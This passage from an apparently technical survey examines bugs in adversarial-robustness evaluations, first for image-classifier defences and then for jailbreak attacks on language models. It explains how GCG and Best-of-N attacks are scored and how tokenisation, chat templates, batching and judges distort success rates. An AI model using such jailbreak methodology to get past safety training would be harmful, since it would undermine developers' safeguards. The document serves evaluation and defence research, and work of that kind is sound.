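One of the two was a 2021 training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the test images. The evaluation code had left the batch normalisation layers in training mode, so they rescaled their inputs using the current batch instead of fixed averages, and the model changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on 100% of the test images and passed the test. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. Because they made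 both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the bug.

The other was a detector, whose designers had attacked only the classifier behind it. Detectors need two versions of the test:

- In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may reject very little on the new task.
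- In the inverted version, the planted example is one that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find a rejected image.

A sound attack must pass both tests. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Zhang and colleagues later ran the test on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, using the defence's original evaluation code. The attack found the planted example only 60% of the time. To see why, they plotted the loss on a flat slice through the space of images. The surface had tall spikes that would trap a gradient search. It became much smoother when they fixed the defence's randomness, and partly smoother when they averaged over many draws. These results suggested EoT as one of the repairs.

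Two flawed evaluations also passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label. If the model mistook a cat for a dog, the attack could change the prediction from "dog" to "cat", correcting the mistake. This bug has no effect on the test because the altered model classifies every original image correctly, so its predictions always match the labels. For the other defence, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images even with 9,999 inner images.

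An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. This happened with four of the stronger attacks that researchers had used to break the 13 defences. The adversarial examples those attacks found remain valid, but a better attack might find more.

### Measuring the search while it runs

The binarisation test reveals that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, looked for the cause in the attack's own records. They defined six indicators, each tied to a repair:

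| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply between nearly identical inputs | EoT |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best candidate |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps or larger ones |
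| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation bound | A different loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. To measure instability, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss $L_0$ at the original image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001. The average relative change, capped at 1, is

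$$V = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

and the indicator triggers at 10%. The value averaged 0.0006 for an adversarially trained model, 0.41 for a defence with many small jumps in its loss, and 1 for one that transforms its input at random.

The indicator for incomplete optimisation is the progress in the last ten steps divided by the progress over the whole run, and it triggers when this reaches 1%. A run of only ten steps therefore scores 100% if it makes any progress.

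The order of the checks saves computing time. An evaluator first tests the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images, because a fault in either would make the full attack useless. If both pass, the evaluator runs the attack on all the images and checks the next three indicators. If none of them triggers and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it without a bound.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, with 100 test images each:

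| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original robust accuracy | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
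| Diverse ensemble | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation shows why a single indicator isn't enough. This defense trains a network so that its usual loss has almost no gradient. The attack made no progress in its last ten steps, so it appeared to have converged. Only the checks for a missing gradient and for failure even with unlimited perturbation size revealed that the attack had never made any progress.

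The results are good evidence that the indicators detect the failures they were designed for. They are weaker evidence that the indicators would detect new failures, because Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven defences knowing that the original evaluations were wrong, and set the thresholds using the same models. No indicator triggered for the two controls, an undefended model with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%, but two models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

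Pintor and colleagues attacked six further models, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, with two versions of APGD. For every model, the attack without a bound failed on at least one of ten images, and they conclude that the robustness figures for all six are unreliable. This goes somewhat too far, because these failures may be false alarms: an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search effectively within the 8/255 bound. The failures are a reason to try other losses, but they don't show that the published figures are wrong.

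### Returning the last candidate

A silent success occurs when an attack finds an adversarial example but does not return it. PGD produces one candidate per step, and a simple implementation returns only the last, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the bound is 8 and each step adds 2, so the candidates are 102, 104, 106 and 108. If the model errs only between 103 and 105, the second candidate is adversarial, but the program returns 108 and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

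Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Maintainers may have changed the code since. The fault matters most when the loss is noisy, because a late step can then easily undo an earlier success. Against the k-winners-take-all defense, the attack had found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. Keeping those examples would by itself have reduced the robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. In a test on a Windows malware detector, the rate of discarded examples was 12%.

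The repair is to remember the best candidate (a sketch with invented names):

```
best = None
for step in range(steps):
    x = project(x + alpha * sign(gradient(x)))
    if fools(model, x) and (best is None or loss(x) > loss(best)):
        best = x
return x if best is None else best
```

An evaluator can also keep track of the best candidate from outside the attack by wrapping the model, as Cinà and colleagues did in *AttackBench*. If the defence is randomised, a candidate may look best only because of lucky noise, so the final score needs fresh draws of the noise.

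When the search fails, the last line of the sketch returns the final candidate, whereas AutoAttack returned the unaltered image. This makes no difference if the evaluator tests the model that AutoAttack attacked. But a transfer attack searches on one model and tests the result on another. If the search fails, the second model receives an unaltered image, although the discarded candidate might have fooled it.

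### Warnings in AutoAttack

Many researchers now rely on AutoAttack to avoid these problems. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular response to the 2019 checklist, because it has fixed settings, checks for convergence and combines different attacks. Fixed settings prevent an evaluator from accidentally choosing weak ones, but they also mean that the attack isn't adapted to an unusual defence.

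In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to AutoAttack for when its standard version may be unsuitable or too weak. According to Pintor and colleagues, these checks print warnings about problems such as random outputs and zero gradients. RobustBench similarly flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound, because Square Attack may fail too.

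The repaired attacks of Pintor and colleagues show how much the choice of loss can matter. They ran the two losses of APGD that AutoAttack uses, cross-entropy and DLR, separately:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-take-all | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes | 3% | 68% | 1% |
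| JPEG compression | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss is reliable by itself, and the better one depends on the defence. Running both and keeping every success would have been enough for defensive distillation and the two detectors, but it would have left the other three defences looking much more robust than they are. The full AutoAttack also includes FAB and Square Attack, which might have lowered those figures.

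### Stored adversarial examples

Saved adversarial examples can serve as another test. *GPromptShield* (2026) uses a collection that Mujkanovic and colleagues built in 2022 for models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They sorted 49 defences into categories, picked a representative of each and designed an adaptive attack against it. The collection contains about 2,700 altered graphs, with budgets of up to 15%.

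A new defence that fails on these stored graphs is vulnerable, however well it withstood its designers' own attack. If the graphs reduce its accuracy more than that attack does under the same budget, the attack is too weak. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the graphs target other defences. *GPromptShield* therefore treats the collection as a minimum standard.

### Checking the gradient itself

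If an attack fails one of these tests, an evaluator can check whether the code computes the gradient correctly. The standard method is to move the input slightly in a direction $v$ and in the opposite direction, and measure how much the loss changes. For a small step $h$,

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \approx v \cdot \nabla L(x) .$$

One test compares the gradient that the attack receives with a finite-difference estimate. The estimate needs only the model's outputs, so a bug in the gradient code can't affect it. Testing every value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 runs of the model, two for each value, but testing a few random directions usually reveals a serious error.

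The check would expose a misplaced wrapper like the one in Sabre. In the earlier example of a filter that averages two values, the loss equals three times the first average minus the second, which simplifies to $x_1 + x_2$. Increasing either input by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01, so both slopes are 1, but the wrapper passes back 3 and −1.

The step $h$ must be small enough that the loss is nearly a straight line across it, but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate. If the loss is between 1 and 2 and the program stores it as a 32-bit number, each value can be off by about 0.00000006. With an $h$ of 0.000001, the estimated slope can then be wrong by 0.06. With an $h$ of 0.001, this rounding error is a thousand times smaller. Using 64-bit numbers for the check avoids most of it. If the model or loss has random components, both runs must use the same random draws, or the difference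 between them will be mostly noise.

A correct gradient can still be useless. Sabre's rounding function with the backwards slope passes this check, because its slope at 0.40 really is −0.1. A much larger step reveals the problem. The function returns 1.03 at 0.70 and −0.01 at 0.10, so the average slope across the whole permitted range is

$$\frac{1.03 - (-0.01)}{0.6} \approx 1.73 .$$

If the change in loss over a small step agrees with the gradient but the change over a step of size ε has the opposite sign, the code is correct and the defence masks its gradients. For whole images, this comparison is only a hint, because an ordinary network's loss also curves over such distances.

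### An attack that is too strong

The staged attack from 2024 would have done well in most of these tests. Its success rate rises with ε, it beats FGSM and gradient-free attacks that obey the bound, and it always succeeds when there is no bound. Doubling the number of stages would have increased its success rate, which under the checklist is a reason to add even more. In the binarisation test, the attack can search a larger region, which contains the planted example and many others. Zimmermann and colleagues count only examples within the ε-ball, so their test would catch the error if the test code measured the distance itself, but not if it relied on the distance recorded by the attack.

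Tests that reward an attack for finding more errors can't tell a stronger search from a broken limit. A reference answer can, because it also shows when an attack should fail. For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$, the smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the score to zero is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

as long as the pixel range doesn't interfere. Take two pixel values of 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and an offset of −0.2. The score is 0.3 and the weights' absolute values add up to 3, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.1. An attack with a bound of 0.11 must change the answer, and an attack with a bound of 0.09 must not.

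Linear models have no misleading local optima, so even a poor search solves them. A small neural network is a better test, and a verification program like those in VNN-COMP can compute the exact answer for it. Comparing the program's answers with the attack's on the same images gives four possible outcomes:

| | Attack finds an example | Attack finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier proves that none exists | The example is invalid or the proof is wrong | Both agree |
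| Verifier finds one | Both agree | The attack is too weak |

Exact answers are rarely available for the model being evaluated, and an attack that does well on a small network may still fail on a large defence that masks its gradients. But code that enforces the limit incorrectly can usually be detected on any model. With a bound of 0.06, the staged attack's faulty loop can change each value by 0.12 in two stages, which is enough to reverse the linear classifier's answer. Correct code keeps the total change to each value within 0.06 however many stages it runs, so it can't reverse the answer.

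## What errors occur in attack code for language models?

In image tests, a program can measure the size of the perturbation, and the dataset supplies the correct label. Attacks on chatbots usually have no norm for measuring the change and no correct label. In an attack called a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make a language model give a reply that its developer trained it not to give. The attacker may write almost any text, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

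In the notation of Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, let $\mathcal{X}^*$ be the set of inputs that a user could actually submit, $f$ the model and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful reply. An attack with input $\tilde{x}$ succeeds if

$$\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{X}^*, \qquad y \sim f(\tilde{x}), \qquad J(y) = 1 .$$

The condition on $\tilde{x}$ replaces the norm limit. The symbol $\sim$ means the model may give a different reply $y$ each time. Coding errors can affect the input, the reply or the judgement.

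### Inputs that nobody could send

A program called a tokeniser splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are numbered pieces such as words or parts of words. Many attacks search directly over tokens. GCG, one of the most widely used, adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps changing them to make the model more likely to comply.

An attack may search over tokens, but a chat service receives text and splits it into tokens itself. Suppose a search ends with the tokens "pine" and "apple" side by side. Written out, they form "pineapple". If the tokeniser has a token for the whole word, it will use that token instead, and the model will receive an input that the search never tried.

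If the program scores the original tokens, it may count a success that no user could reproduce, which makes the model look less robust than it is. If it scores the text, the result is valid, but the search was optimizing a different input, which can weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

Most attack code guards against this by turning the added tokens into text, tokenising that text again and discarding the candidate if the tokens have changed. This check misses merges between the added text and the text around it. If the request ends in "pine" and the attack adds "apple", the added part passes by itself, even though the tokeniser may merge the two words. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack library of the same name that tokenises the whole conversation instead. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, this check discarded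 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for the usual check. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the usual check were unreachable.

The effect on success rates seems to be small. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and it succeeded on 78 of 100 requests with the usual check and 77 with the stricter one. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) tokenised its candidates again before scoring them and reported no noticeable change in the success rate. Still, an individual published success may be impossible to reproduce from text. The problem was already known from attacks on text classifiers, and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) computed all its accuracy figures after tokenising again.

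Whether such a success counts depends on the threat model. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) notes that "revolution" can be one token or four ("re", "v", "ol" and "ution"). People who run an open model on their own computers can feed it either version, so an evaluation of that threat may count successes that use unusual splits, but an evaluation of a chat service may not.

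Control tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and users of a chat service normally can't enter them. Beyer and colleagues found that even widely used attack code often fails to exclude them, which makes a hosted model look less robust than it is.

### A missing space

GCG measures its progress by how likely the model is to begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. Llama 2 produces a whitespace token before the first word of every reply, but its tokeniser doesn't add that token to the phrase. If the programmer forgets to add it, the attack has to force the model to skip the space, which is hard and unrelated to safety.

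Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with and without the space on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the space and 63% without it. The gap is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bug made the model look much more robust than it was, and a reader of the replies couldn't have noticed it, because software often removes such spaces when it turns tokens into text. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the model's actual replies with the target phrase token by token.

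*AdversariaLLM* reports that its tokenisation fixes together raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by up to 28%. Most of that gain probably comes from fixing the missing space, since the stricter check for unreachable inputs made little difference on Llama 3.1.

### The wrong chat template

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template. The template puts control tokens around each turn and may include a system message with standing instructions for the model. An evaluation that uses the wrong template tests the model in a format that it doesn't receive in normal use.

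Beyer and colleagues changed one setting at a time in an attack on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Change from the reference setup | GCG success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's template, strict token check, 16-bit numbers) | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Usual token check | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers | 71% |
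| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests per row, each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so most of these differences could be chance, but the drop to 47% is too large for that. Leaving out the system message made the model look far more robust, while the library's default template may have made it look slightly less robust, so a template error can bias the result in either direction. Beyer and colleagues also mention a 14% drop for 8-bit weights, but that comparison also changes the template. With the same template, the drop is six points.

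Evaluators can't reuse one format for every model, even within a family. Meta recommended a system message for Llama 3.1 but not for Llama 2. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same evaluation sends a different input the next day. *AdversariaLLM* saves every token the model receives, including those from the template, so that evaluators can see such changes.

### The same prompt, a different reply

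Rounding can change a model's reply to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. In BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078.

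Servers process several prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of such sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the model chooses a different word, the rest of the reply can differ too.

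Yuan and colleagues tested models on twelve combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for reply length. Both standard deviations fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. Reasoning models write very long replies, so an early change can alter more of the text than it would in a short refusal.

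The effect appears to be much smaller for refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the same prompts on three small models at different batch sizes. An automatic scorer changed its safety verdict in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed replies and found a real change in behaviour in only 17, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. The scorer had mostly reacted to changes in how refusals were worded. Only one person reviewed the replies, so the corrected rate is rough.

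The changes had no consistent direction. Across 15 models, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test that varied which other prompts shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe replies. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspicious cases with software that keeps the order of calculation the same at every batch size, and the number of changed verdicts fell from 22 to 0.

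Evaluators can use such software on their own machines, but they can't control a commercial service. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab names changing server load, and thus batch size, as the main reason hosted models' outputs vary. An attack that tries many prompts and stops at the first success will benefit from this variation, much as image attacks can benefit from lucky noise in a randomised defence. The model then looks less robust than it would if the evaluator reran the successful prompt.

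Some batch effects are too large for rounding to explain. When *AdversariaLLM* put prompts of different lengths into one batch, a standard function reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's unbatched replies only 19% of the time. A replacement function raised this to 71%. But the replacement doesn't help every model, since Phi-3-mini's replies diverged earlier with it than with the standard function.

Greedy decoding can also make a model look more robust than it is in use. Chat services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model whose most likely reply is a refusal may still comply some of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend drawing several replies under realistic settings and judging each one.

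### Replies cut short

Evaluation code often limits the length of replies to save time. If a model begins by agreeing but later refuses, the limit may cut off the refusal, and the judge may then record a successful attack. This makes the model look less robust than it is. If the harmful part of a reply comes after a long introduction, the limit may cut that part off and make the model look more robust than it is.

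Beyer and colleagues point out that researchers still have no common standard for reply length, although earlier work found that it affects success rates. Some researchers fix the number of tokens the model writes, while others fix the number the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole reply, up to the token that marks the end of the model's turn, which the code must recognise correctly. *AdversariaLLM* lists wrong end markers among the common faults in model software, and a wrong marker may cause the program to keep generating text after the reply should have ended.

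### Judges that see harm where there is none

The simplest automated judge counts an attack as successful whenever the reply contains no refusal phrase. It therefore counts gibberish and polite changes of subject as successes, which makes the attacked model look less robust than it is. A language model can judge replies more accurately, but it also makes mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human raters. It ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. The human raters judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts). On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automatic judges did little better than chance.

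"Coin flip" is too harsh a description of these judges in general, because the sample left out every reply that StrongREJECT had rated safe. Those included most of the obvious refusals, which other judges would probably have classified correctly. The sample contained only real successes and harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as successes. Still, a reported success rate counts only the replies marked as successes, so errors among them matter most.

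False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, tried each request up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, 10,000 attempts produce ten false successes on average, even if the model never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of marked replies that are truly harmful. In a hypothetical example, an attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 0.2 drops to 18%, while an attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 0.5 drops only to 30%. In one of the paper's comparisons, this correction moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

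Another remedy is to collect several marked replies for each request. If each is truly harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ is harmful is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N .$$

For $p = 0.22$, this rises from 22% with one reply to 92% with ten. The true chance is probably lower, because real replies to the same request aren't independent and the judge may get them wrong for the same reason. Neither remedy accounts for harmful replies that the judge missed, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

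Judges can miss harm because of a reply's tone. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A reply that apologises and then complies might therefore pass as safe. Panels of judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

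### When the judge decides the ranking

Beyer and colleagues scored 5,269,564 replies with both StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge. StrongREJECT consistently reported lower success rates, but the gap varied by attack and model, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. This unevenness means that switching judges can change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

They also re-examined a published comparison of two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. The automatic judge rated about 87.5% of o1's replies and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge had underestimated the safety of both models,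 but Claude's by more than twice as much.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a test set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable. Their average accuracy on it is still only 70%, and the set excludes the kinds of harm that are hardest to judge.

### Which checks carry over from images

The practice of checking saved examples in a separate script works for text too, with some changes. In outline, again with invented names:

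```
# check_text.py
tokens = tokenise(official_template(saved_conversation))
assert tokens == saved_tokens
replies = [send(saved_conversation) for _ in range(20)]
save("replies.json", replies)          # complete, before judging
```

The assertion fails if tokens have merged, the attack used another template or the date has changed. The tokeniser must treat the user's message as plain text, so that a control marker typed into it doesn't become a control token. The template should come from the model's developer, because the check can't detect a wrong template that both scripts share. For a hosted model, the evaluator usually can't see the tokens and can only resend the conversation through the ordinary interface.

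Keeping the judge separate lets other researchers score the same replies again. *AdversariaLLM* saves the conversation, tokens, replies and scores for each step of an attack. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users when their settings differ from the published ones.

The norm check has no direct counterpart for language models. Evaluators can instead limit the attacker's number of queries or amount of computation, both of which *AdversariaLLM* records. Such limits make attacks easier to compare but don't define which inputs are allowed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates are between things that can't be compared.

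There is also no dataset label that shows whether a jailbreak succeeded. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. An evaluator who required working instructions would report a lower success rate for the same replies, even if the code had no bugs. Even with written criteria, the researchers disagreed with hired raters on about 5% of 90 assignments they checked. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, for instance on 100 replies.
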